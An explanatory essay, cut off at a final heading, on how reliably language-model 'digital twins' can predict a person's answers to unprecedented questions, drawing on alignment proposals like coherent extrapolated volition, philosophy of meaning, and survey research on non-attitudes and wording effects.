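# How reliable are predicted human answers to unprecedented questions?

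## What it means to put an unprecedented question to a model of a person

A model of a person is any system that predicts what a particular person would say or choose. Researchers now make such models by giving a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, an interview with the person or their survey answers, and telling it to reply as they would. It will then answer almost anything. People sometimes ask it about situations nobody has been in, such as life in a society run by machines. For these unprecedented questions, there are no past human responses to look up.

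Ana is a fictional 54-year-old nurse who has given a long recorded interview about her life and opinions. She talks about her thirty years on hospital wards, her mother's last illness and a quarrel with managers over staffing. She believes that patients should decide what happens to their own bodies and that nobody should have a child they cannot look after. She resents managers who treat nurses as interchangeable. The interview doesn't cover minds in software. Someone then asks a model of Ana whether a person copied into software should be free to make a thousand more copies.

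The reply comes at once, in Ana's plain manner: her mind is her own business, but a thousand copies are a thousand people who need looking after, so there should be a limit and someone to apply to.

That sounds like her, which is weak evidence that she would say it. Language models produce fluent text on any topic, and these sentences could have come from Ana's remarks about children, from what nurses tend to write, or from decades of fiction and philosophy about copied minds. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a process that replaces a man called Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Labeling the output "what Fred wants" doesn't make it what Fred wants.

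### From prompt to emulation

The crudest model of Ana is a language model given a one-line description of her: female, 54, nurse. A digital twin uses a fuller record, meaning the information the model receives about the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting from prompts such as a request for their life story. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To query a twin, the researchers prompted the language model with the person's whole transcript, an instruction to imitate that person, and the question.

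Park and colleagues identify at least two ways the model uses a transcript. Sometimes it retrieves an answer that the person gave while talking about something else. Sometimes it infers one. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that she has no supervisor at work, because a full-time student probably has no job. Participants had stated the answer in their interviews for about one in ten of the scored questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and had given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten more. Roughly half the questions had neither, even though they were ordinary questions about work, religion and politics. Ana's twin has no answer about copying to retrieve. Either her other opinions support an inference or the answer comes from elsewhere, most likely from what *Psychometric Comparability of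 LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls "statistical regularities acquired in pretraining", the patterns a language model picks up from its training text.

The most detailed model would be a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a brain closely enough to respond as its owner would. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might work from either a complete readout of someone's brain-state or an approximate model of the mind. An emulation would not be limited by a sparse record of the person, but its builders would still have to choose which conditions to reproduce, such as hunger. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives reasons for both choices. Hunger might be left out because it makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, or kept in because having been hungry is part of what makes people sympathise with others who are. For Ana, the equivalent might be the end of a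 night shift. An emulation of Ana would also be a software copy itself, so unlike the Ana who gave the interview, it would have a personal stake in how many copies the law allows.

### Near and far novelty

Suppose the question had been whether relatives should be able to watch a live video feed from the ward. Ana may never have considered it, but she knows wards, cameras and anxious families. This is near novelty, where the question is new but concerns familiar kinds of things. In far novelty, the question concerns kinds of things that nobody has encountered.

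The copying question is far from Ana's experience, but not entirely. It involves consent and the duty to look after dependants, and she has dealt with both for decades. But she has never had to think about a thousand people who all remember her mother's funeral and all have the same claim to her flat. They might be like her children, like her sisters, or simply her. Her opinions about children are relevant only if the copies resemble children in the way that matters, and she can't tell from experience whether they do.

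Some answers can still be predicted even when the question is far from anything the person has considered. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want written in the code of a friendly AI. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. But the present Fred would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Likewise, Ana would surely object to someone making a thousand copies in order to torment them, and we hardly need her interview to predict that. It is much harder to predict from anything she has said whether she would permit a thousand copies who all agreed to exist.

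A question that no person has ever faced may still have been written about, and a model may have been trained on that text. This makes it hard to judge from a model's past successes how it will handle far novelty. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that if a language model matches human responses because the scenario was in its training data, the match is weak evidence of how it will do on related scenarios that were not. Checks for this are rare. The same paper cites a review by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies compared language models' predictions on novel scenarios with human predictions about the same data, so even near novelty has had little testing of that kind.

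### Why alignment theorists want such answers

Park and colleagues mention practical uses for predicted answers, including policy development and estimating how a sudden shock might affect people before any data on it exist. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, has a more ambitious use for them. Nobody has managed to write human values down in full, so some theorists propose specifying an AI's values indirectly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, named after this approach, gives the example of defining those values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

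The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A follows Fred's decision but doesn't give him what he wants. Under CEV, a superintelligent AI should likewise work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and it should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The wishes may include replacing CEV with something better. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains the motive with the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A procedure that follows people's views as they learn and argue would have avoided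 imposing that goal on their descendants.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the goal mathematically exact. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal as taking a mathematical model of a single human brain, specifying an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good, and giving the AI whatever utility function (a rule that assigns every possible world a number for how good it is) the brain arrives at. Christiano later restated the core idea in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, defining the utility U(w) of a world w as how good he would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. This number can be defined without being computed, like the number of primes below 2^(2^100), so the AI would have to estimate it. Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to controlling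 AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

In both proposals, the AI's goal consists of the replies people would give under conditions they have never been in, so an error in predicting those replies is an error in the goal. Asking Ana can't replace prediction, because nobody can give her several centuries to think.

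Not everyone in the field accepts the premise. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem", and prefers to set minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no predicted wish may override. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and holds that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. These are arguments about what to build, but the last two also bear on prediction. If Ana's views would never settle however long she reflected, there is no correct forecast of where they would settle.

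### Three replies one might be predicting

"What would Ana say?" is ambiguous. Her immediate reply is what she would say if a colleague read her the question in the corridor tomorrow. Her informed reply is what she would say after someone explained the situation, including whether the copies think and feel, what they cost to run, and whether anyone can switch them off. Her reflective reply is what she would say after much more learning, thinking and discussion, which might change her view or give her one for the first time. Yudkowsky's measure of "distance" increases in similar steps, from a person's actual decision to a wish she would agree with only after extended education and argument.

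The three can differ even if Ana makes no mistake. She might say no in the corridor because she finds the idea grotesque, and yes an hour later when she hears that every copy would have agreed beforehand. Nobody knows what she would think after a year of arguing about it with her sister.

They also differ in how far anyone can check them. A researcher can get the immediate reply by asking for it, and the informed reply by explaining the issue first, but the explanation then influences the reply. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could teach this person about circular preferences and then ask what they want, but the answer might vary wildly with how one explained the concept. An explanation of copying could influence the answer at least as much. For example, calling the copies "people" or "instances"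 already suggests an answer.

It is not even clear when the reflection behind a reflective reply should stop. Christiano offers a criterion in *implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and let R[J] be the answers he would write down after a few days' thought while able to consult J. If J = R[J], further reflection leaves the answers unchanged, and J is his considered judgment. He notes that at least one such function always exists, provided it may be randomized. There could be several, however, and they could disagree. Long reflection may also change the person doing it. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the educated Freds, and Christiano remarks in *Indirect decision theory* that people might have to become very different to evaluate whole possible worlds, which is one reason he would rather have them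 judge single actions.

Which reply matters depends on the use. A pollster wants what Ana would say tomorrow, while CEV and the 2012 proposal need what she would say after reflection. Park and colleagues tested twins against survey answers, personality scores and choices in experiments, which are all close to immediate replies. Without further argument, good results on those tests do not show that twins can predict reflective replies.

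### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the model predicts that Ana would favor a limit on copies, but when someone asks her, she says people should make as many as they like. What went wrong?

Perhaps the caller rings again a week later, words the question a little differently, and Ana says good heavens, no. In that case she has no settled answer, meaning one that she would give across all fair presentations of the question and on repeated asking. The model cannot have missed her view, because there wasn't one, and any firm opinion it attributed to her was a confabulated answer: fluent, and resting on nothing in Ana. A better record would not have helped. Even a perfect emulation would waver as she does, and someone who asked it only once would never notice. (She may still have a settled informed reply. People do sometimes waver until they understand what is at issue.)

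Or perhaps Ana gives the same answer however the caller phrases the question, because she once spent two years helping a patient fight a hospital board over fertility treatment and came away certain that no committee should decide who may exist. The interview never covered this, so the model falls back towards its default answer, the one it gives when it has no information about the person. This is the kind of error that a longer interview can correct. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality questionnaires: for people with unusually high or low trait values, predictions often drifted back to average answers. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-4, an old model, so the size of the effect may have changed.

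The remaining possibility is that Ana and the model understood the question differently. She pictured a copy as something like a phone backup, and saw no reason to ration backups. The model's reply was about a thousand people who need looking after. Psychologists who compare questionnaires across groups test for measurement invariance, which holds when a question measures the same thing in each group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* lists testing for it among the purposes for which digital twins are least defensible. Far novelty makes the problem worse because nothing has yet fixed what Ana means by "copy" in the way that her working life fixes what she means by "ward".

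A matching answer from Ana on the telephone would not have shown that the model was reliable either. She might have agreed that there should be a limit because storage costs money. She and the model would then have used the same words about different things, and they would probably have disagreed once the caller asked whether one copy may delete another.

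## Finding out whether the person has an answer at all

A prediction of what Ana would say about copying can be right or wrong only if there is something she would say. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything she would say to a question this remote.

The natural view is that Ana already has an answer to the copying question, even though nobody has asked her. She has dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond in a certain way if a certain situation arises, and presumably one of them covers this question. A disposition can exist without being triggered, as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, a good enough model would predict her existing answer before the caller asks.

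### How far dispositions reach

Saul Kripke attacked a related view in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has done plenty of addition, but never with a number as large as 57. If asked for 68 + 57, she will say 125. Kripke then defines a strange operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus all along, so that 125 is the correct way to go on and 5 is a mistake.

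The obvious candidate for the fact that she means plus is her disposition to say 125. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though their sum is the right answer if she means plus. A defender can say that she would give it if her brain were big enough and she lived long enough. But nobody knows what a person with a hugely enlarged brain would do. She might go mad, or start quadding. One could stipulate that she would still be able to carry out what she means by "plus", but that assumes the fact that her disposition was supposed to supply. Kripke adds that people also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one still means addition, so what a person would say can differ from what she means even with small numbers.

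Ana has used the word "person" for decades, always for beings with one body and a past that nobody else had. Her usage fits equally well with two rules that differ only in cases that have never arisen. Under one, every copy of a person is a separate person with a claim to care, while under the other, a thousand copies are one person in a thousand places.

The point about finite dispositions doesn't affect the reply Ana would give in the corridor, because the copying question is one sentence long and she can hear it. But it is a serious problem for the reply that Christiano's 2012 proposal needs, which is the one she would give after centuries of reflection. To reflect for that long, Ana would need an extended life and probably an altered brain, and whoever specifies the alterations would partly determine what she says.

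Jerry Fodor answered Kripke in *A Theory of Content* (1990) by pointing out that scientists routinely rely on idealizations without knowing everything that would follow if they were true. They accept the ideal gas law, for example, though nobody can say what the world would be like if gas molecules had no size. That seems fair for addition, but it helps less with Ana. Scientists can trust the gas law because real gases at low pressure come close to obeying it, but nobody has a series of slightly idealized Anas whose answers about copying get closer and closer to one value.

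Friedrich Waismann had described a similar gap in everyday words in his essay "Verifiability" (1945). People use the word "cat" without trouble, but the rules for the word don't settle whether it still applies if a creature that looks and behaves like a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nobody had such an animal in mind when learning or teaching those rules. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, and one could fix that by setting a number of grains. Open texture can't be removed this way, because nobody can list in advance all the circumstances a definition would have to cover. So if Ana's answers about copies vary, a more careful question will remove some of the variation but may well leave the rest.

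### When values give no single verdict

People's values, like their words, can fail to cover a new situation. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Intuitively, we think there isn't. Most people also think it is bad to brainwash others into obedience. He then imagines an AI so persuasive that it could rewrite a person's goals in ten minutes of pleasant conversation. People approved of short friendly chats in a world where no chat could do that, and it is hard to work out afterwards how much their approval depended on that fact.

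Armstrong has since called such situations "morally underdefined". A situation is underdefined when several extensions of a person's existing values fit equally well but lead to different judgments about it. His favorite example is from the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether a president had the power to stop a state from seceding. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. Lincoln, his successor, claimed war powers and acted to prevent it. Both could build on precedent. Armstrong thinks there was no hidden answer for either man to find, because the question had never come up and people hadn't decided it.

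A constitutional lawyer might reject this example because the Constitution lets Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections, so Lincoln may have read it better than Buchanan did. I don't think the example depends on whether he did.

Anyone predicting in 1859 what "the Constitution" would require of a president had to choose between two defensible readings. Which one prevailed depended a good deal on who held the office when the question arose.

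A forecaster working from Ana's interview is in much the same position. Her view of patients' rights suggests that copying should be unrestricted, while her view of parents' duties suggests a limit. Which view applies depends on whether making a copy is more like having an operation or having a baby, and she has never had a reason to decide.

### The physical reply

Ana is a physical system, so there is always a fact about what she would say, whatever Kripke and Waismann showed about meaning. Her exact state at a given moment, together with the caller's exact words and tone of voice, determines her response, even if she only says "you what?" A perfect emulation given the same input would produce the same output. If physics is partly a matter of chance, these conditions determine the probability of each response instead.

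This is true, but it does little to show that the person has an answer. A coin tossed with an exact force from an exact height also lands in a definite way, and nobody concludes that the coin prefers heads. Suppose one caller chats with Ana about children before she answers, and she says there should be a limit. Another caller mentions phone backups first, and she says people can do as they like. Both replies are facts about her, but her values were the same on both calls. The replies differed because of the presentation, meaning the wording, order, examples and explanation that went with the question.

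The physical reply suggests that a researcher could better study the whole spread of replies Ana would give across fair presentations of the question, rather than just one. If those replies vary widely, she has no settled answer, which is also a fact about her dispositions. Her answers can be more or less settled. She might be firm that tormenting copies is wrong, fairly firm that somebody should be responsible for them, and inconsistent about how many there may be.

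People will disagree about which wordings are fair. Lying to Ana about whether the copies can feel pain is clearly unfair, but people who want unrestricted copying will think the phrase "new people" is loaded, and their opponents will think the same of "backups". There is no neutral party to decide, so the best available procedure is probably to collect wordings from both sides and fix the list before hearing any answers.

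### Opinions that arrive with the question

Survey researchers have long found that some people give opinions on subjects they know almost nothing about. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist. HuffPost reports that 20 to 40 percent of people in the team's national samples gave opinions on fictitious or unknown laws. In one of the team's experiments, offering people the option of saying they hadn't thought much about the issue cut the share with an opinion on the imaginary act from 24 percent to 4 percent, so about five in six of the opinions depended on that option being absent.

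HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the exercise online during Barack Obama's presidency, with "unsure" as an option, and 15 percent took a side. In other versions of the question, they named a supporter. When people read that Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats disagreed. When they read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed. Each version went to more than 600 people. Naming a single supporter had a large effect, which matters for copying because no party has a well-known position on it yet. The first famous politician to take one may quickly create many opinions.

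These answers were not random, though. *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) used a British survey from August 2006 in which interviewers asked about two imaginary bills. Fifteen percent of people supported or opposed the Monetary Control Bill, and 11 percent did so for the Agricultural Trade Bill. A further fifth to a quarter chose the middle of the scale, perhaps to avoid admitting ignorance. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to support the trade bill. The paper's speculative explanation is that people guessed the bill concerned aid and debt relief for poor countries, a prominent issue at the time, and gave their real opinion on that.

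In the same survey, people who knew more about politics were less likely to offer an opinion on the trade bill, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had just asked about it, possibly because it is awkward to have no view after claiming to follow politics.

So a reply can draw on sincere, long-held convictions and still not be an opinion about the thing in the question. If Ana says there should be a limit on copies, and her answer fits her politics and temperament perfectly, we would expect the same fit whether she had a settled view or had guessed what copying is and answered about that. The comparison with the Public Affairs Act is limited, because the Act has no content at all, whereas a thousand copies of a person is a situation that can be described and that Ana could learn about.

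### Asking the same people again

Bishop's method exposes opinions on made-up issues, but it can't show how many opinions on real issues are equally thin. To find that out, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews with a panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to the same policy questions correlated only weakly over two years, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to everybody else.

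Low correlations alone might just mean that people had changed their minds, but Converse also had evidence from the timing of the answers. If views drift, answers four years apart should resemble each other less than answers two years apart. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they resembled each other about equally. That pattern would appear if some people had a fixed view and many more answered as if tossing a coin each time. He later named the coin-toss answers "non-attitudes", in an essay that the encyclopedia article *Philip Converse* dates to 1970.

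Others read the same interviews differently. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply from 1974, rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, partly because someone with a real attitude can still give varying answers. A person who mildly favours public housing might say "agree" one year and "not sure" another. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from a lack of attitudes. The dispute was never fully settled, and three interviews per person are too few to settle it. It matters in practice for Ana because a vague question can be rewritten, although if Waismann is right, some of the vagueness in "copy" will remain however the question is worded.

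The studies of imaginary laws also suggest that people who lack an opinion don't necessarily answer at random, as if flipping a coin. They may consistently answer one way under one wording and the opposite way under another, so repeating a question word for word can make a view look firmer than it is.

### Arguing for the opposite

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some of the statements were printed on a paper slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page, exposing reversed versions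 of the same statements next to the participants' own ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had just said, as judged by three raters who did not know the original answers. Participants missed reversals of strong opinions too. The unnoticed reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals.

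Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no moral views, since it would mean that half of Sweden had no articulated attitude to the most visible moral issues of the day. Trust in the form could explain part of the result. Participants were looking at what seemed to be their own answers from minutes earlier, and it's reasonable to trust such a record over a faint sense that something is off. The experiment did not include a second, blank questionnaire, so we can't tell from it how many would have returned to their original answers without the false record in front of them.

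The evidence that people's reasons are a poor guide to their earlier views is harder to explain away. Participants argued coherently for positions they had never chosen, and their arguments matched the strength of the rating on the doctored form. If Ana defends a limit on copies with a thoughtful speech about dependants, that doesn't show she held the view before the caller rang, and a similar speech from her digital twin would be even weaker evidence that she did.

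Asking people how sure they are may not help much either. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the switch. Politically active people noticed it more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract principles. Practical involvement with a question, unlike general conviction, may therefore make an opinion more stable, but hardly anyone has practical involvement with copied minds.

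### What people say about digital minds

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, varied the form of a question about digital minds. In May 2024 they asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when, if ever, an AI system would have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view. Some respondents saw dates and gave a probability for each, while others saw probabilities and gave a year for each. Among the public, the median probability for 2100 was 60 percent in the first format, but in the second format the median year by which people were 90 percent confident was 2075.

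Despite the gap between those two numbers, the researchers found no significant difference between the median forecasts from the two formats when they fitted a full probability curve to each respondent's answers. The formats may therefore give similar dates for when such a system becomes more likely than not, and differ mainly at high probabilities. That would make sense, because the second format had no option for "never", yet the public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25 percent. Someone who gives "never" a 25 percent chance cannot be 90 percent confident that it will happen by any year. At least half the public put the chance of "never" that high or higher, and any of them who named a year for 90 percent gave an answer that the form required but their own beliefs ruled out.

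Each respondent saw only one format, so the survey can't show whether any individual's answer would have stayed the same in another. It also measured forecasts rather than moral judgments, and a person could be very unsure when AI systems will feel pain but have a firm view on whether it would be wrong to hurt them.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* surveyed 1,007 people about mind uploading, the digital copying of an individual's brain and mind. The people least likely to approve of it morally were those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. This correlation with values and deeper beliefs shows that the answers weren't random, but Labour voters' answers about the imaginary trade bill weren't random either. The survey also questioned people at only one point in time, so it doesn't establish that a believer would give the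 same answer if the interviewer described uploading as a treatment for dementia.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a better example of how answers to a far-off question can change with its presentation. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Most people who hear the story say they would not plug in, and philosophers often take this to show that people value contact with reality. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the story, so that you learn you are already in the machine and must choose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of the students who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them, compared with 13 percent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

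If contact with reality were what mattered to people, far more than half should have left the machine in the version without details. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, a preference for whatever state one is already in, and concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's story is no evidence that people value reality. The numbers deserve some caution because each group had 24 students, so 54 percent is thirteen people. The prison version also changes the facts, not only the presentation, and someone who values reality a great deal may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The version without details is more informative because it mainly changes where the person starts.

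Ana's question, "Should people be free to make copies?", also has a starting point, with a world without copies as the norm. She may take it as a different question if she is asked whether a government should take away the right to copy from people who have had it for fifty years.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

De Brigard's students at least knew what ordinary life is like. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices where people don't know what an outcome would be like, such as becoming a vampire or having a first child. In standard decision theory, you give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that you can't assign that value if it depends on what the outcome is like to live through and you can only learn that by living through it. The experience may also change what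 you care about, in which case you will judge the outcome by different preferences from those you had when you chose it.

If a caller asks Ana how much she would enjoy waking up as one of a thousand Anas, it seems clear that she has no answer. Any number she gives on a scale from 0 to 10 will reflect her feelings about something else, such as being a twin or being crowded.

Richard Pettigrew replies that a chooser can treat the missing value as another uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what parenthood will be like can still look at other parents. If six in ten people like her rate it at 9 and the rest rate it at 2, its expected value for her is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, and she can compare that with the value of staying childless without knowing what a 9 or a 2 would feel like. This seems right as decision theory. Paul doubts that it captures what people want from such a choice, because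 they would have to set aside their own point of view in favor of statistics about strangers. The reply has a more basic problem with unprecedented questions, because numbers like the 0.6 and the 9 would be guesses when nobody has had the experience, such as waking up as a copy.

Many of the questions we might ask Ana don't depend on what copying is like. She can think that someone should be responsible for each copy, or that nobody should make copies in order to hurt them, without knowing how it feels to be one. Paul herself allows that a person can choose an experience to discover what it is like, and people can like or dislike discovery before they have the experience. Paul's argument is a good reason to distrust predictions like "Ana would love it", but not predicted answers to every question about copies.

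### A test of how much the presentation decides

Researchers can test a living person by combining Bishop's varied wordings with Converse's repeated interviews. They write several fair presentations of a question, put each one to her more than once, and compare how much her answers differ between presentations with how much they differ between repeats of the same one.

Here is how that might go for Ana, with invented numbers. She answers on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor). One question is familiar: should a hospital need a patient's permission before sharing her records? Four presentations of it give average answers of 7.8, 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9. The other is whether the law should limit the number of copies a person may make. When the question describes the copies as backups her average is 3. It is 5 when they are second selves, 8 when they are new people and 4 when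 they are running instances. Within any one presentation, for both questions, her answers vary slightly from one occasion to the next, with a variance of 0.5. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

If she answers each presentation equally often, the total variance of her answers is B + W, where B is the variance among the four averages and W is the variance within a presentation. Differences in presentation explain B / (B + W) of the total.

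For the hospital question, the overall mean is 7.95. The four averages differ from it by 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, and the mean of the squared differences is B = 0.0125. The share is 0.0125 / 0.5125, or about 2 percent. For the copying question, the overall mean is 5, the differences are 2, 0, 3 and 1, and B = (4 + 0 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 3.5. The share is 3.5 / 4.0, or about 88 percent.

A model that predicts 8 for the hospital question is predicting something about Ana. A prediction of 5 for the copying question matches her average exactly, but it's hard to say what the model got right, because she gives answers near 5 only when the caller talks about second selves.

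The share can mislead on its own. Someone who has no view and picks numbers at random from 0 to 10 will average about 5 under every presentation, so B and the share will both be close to zero. Her W, at around 10, shows that she is guessing. The share can also be high when the answer is settled. If Ana repeated herself exactly under each wording of the hospital question, W would be zero and presentation would explain 100 percent of the variance, even though her answers differed between wordings by 0.3 points or less, which is too little to matter. An answer is settled only if B and W are both small in absolute terms.

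With only five answers per presentation and a W of 0.5, chance would make the averages differ a little even if wording had no effect, giving a B of about 0.08. The hospital question's B of 0.0125 is below that, so there is no sign that wording affects it. The B of 3.5 for copying is far above the 0.08 expected by chance.

The test is hard to run on one person. Ana will remember what she said last time and may repeat it to seem consistent, so the researchers would have to space out the calls and ask the question among others. If they wait too long, she may change her mind, possibly because the earlier calls made her think about it. Researchers usually avoid these problems by giving different presentations to different random groups, as Dreksler and colleagues did with their two formats. But W then includes ordinary disagreement between people. If it rises to 6, the same four averages give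 a share of 3.5 / 9.5, or 37 percent, although the wording affects answers as strongly as before. Group averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If "new people" raises half the respondents' answers by three points and lowers the other half's by three, the average stays the same.

The presentations should also give the same information. If only one version includes the fact that the copies can suffer, Ana may sensibly change her answer because of it, and the test will count the change as instability. Even when the facts are the same, the outlying answer may be the least distorted one. Ana might have clearly understood the situation only when she gave the 8 for "new people".

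The test also misses the case where Ana mistakes a copy for a phone backup. She could answer 2 under all four presentations, but her stable opinion would only be about backups. Other people may well make the same mistake, so a large survey would show the same reassuring agreement. Rewording the question won't reveal the mistake if none of the versions correct it. Ana might reveal it if she is asked, before she gives any rating, what the copies do all day, whether one of them could be lonely, and whether she could delete one if she needed the space.

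## Working out an answer from what the person already values

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can predict what people want in situations they have never met, without asking them. For example, he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his room tonight, even though he doesn't know the cousin and has never seen him near a scorpion. He can predict this because the cousin presumably cares about his health, and a scorpion threatens it.

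People care about far more than they ever get to show, which creates what De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. An AI could learn everything a person reveals about her values and still not know how she values the rest, including technologies that don't exist yet and disasters that haven't happened. Data about other people can fill part of the gap. Spotify, for example, can suggest a band you have never heard because people with similar tastes like it. This can't work for an unprecedented question, because nobody has answered it yet.

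### How one value follows from another

He answers that most values are instrumental, meaning that we want one thing because we expect it to bring about or prevent another. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. We can infer that she will want the vaccination if we know that she dreads flu and trusts vaccines, or infer that she dreads flu if we see her getting vaccinated. A system that recorded only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would predict that she wants the vaccination even if she were already immune. An interview in which Ana explains her opinions is therefore more useful for modelling her than a list of ratings.

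De Font-Reaulx turns the idea into a formula for the value of any outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

V(o) is how much the person values o overall, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, or what it is worth to her for its own sake. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ are the other things that she thinks o would make more or less likely. For each of them,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

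P(x|o) is the probability she gives to x if o happens, and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is the value she can expect, as far as x is concerned, if o happens, and the second is the value if it doesn't.

Suppose o is an unprecedented catastrophe, such as self-copying machines that strip the oxygen from the air over cities, and x is Ana's death in the following year. In this invented example, she values death at −100 and survival at 0, and she puts her chance of dying at 0.30 with the machines and 0.01 without them. The first bracket is −30 and the second is −1, so the impact is −29 and V(o) = r(o) − 29. Ana will oppose the machines unless she values them for their own sake at more than 29, nearly a third of the value she places on her life.

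The invented numbers hardly affect the sign of the result. The formula simplifies to [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)], which is negative whenever she would rather live than die and thinks the event makes dying more likely. A model could be badly wrong about the size of both differences and still correctly predict that she would object. This works however strange the event is, as long as its effects on familiar things are clear. It is the best argument that predictions about very unfamiliar events can be sound.

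But almost everybody would give the same answer about the oxygen, so a model can predict Ana's answer without a record of her. The record is more useful where people's values differ. In a society run by machines, software might move nurses to a different ward every hour. Ana would probably object, because she resents managers who treat nurses as interchangeable, while a colleague who gets bored easily might be delighted. Predicting Ana's own reaction still takes only the values she already has and a guess about how the software would affect what she values.

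De Font-Reaulx says the calculation should treat o as if someone had intervened to bring it about, so that we don't credit it with things it doesn't cause. For example, Ana might reason that a hospital able to copy minds can probably cure dementia too. Learning that copying exists would then make a cure seem more likely to her, but it would be a mistake to count the cure as a benefit of copying.

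The probabilities are also Ana's own, and they may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who smokes only because he believes it does almost no harm, and leaves open whether an AI should help him do it. A forecaster would use Ana's own probabilities to predict her immediate reply, and corrected ones to approximate her informed reply.

### Where the calculation stops

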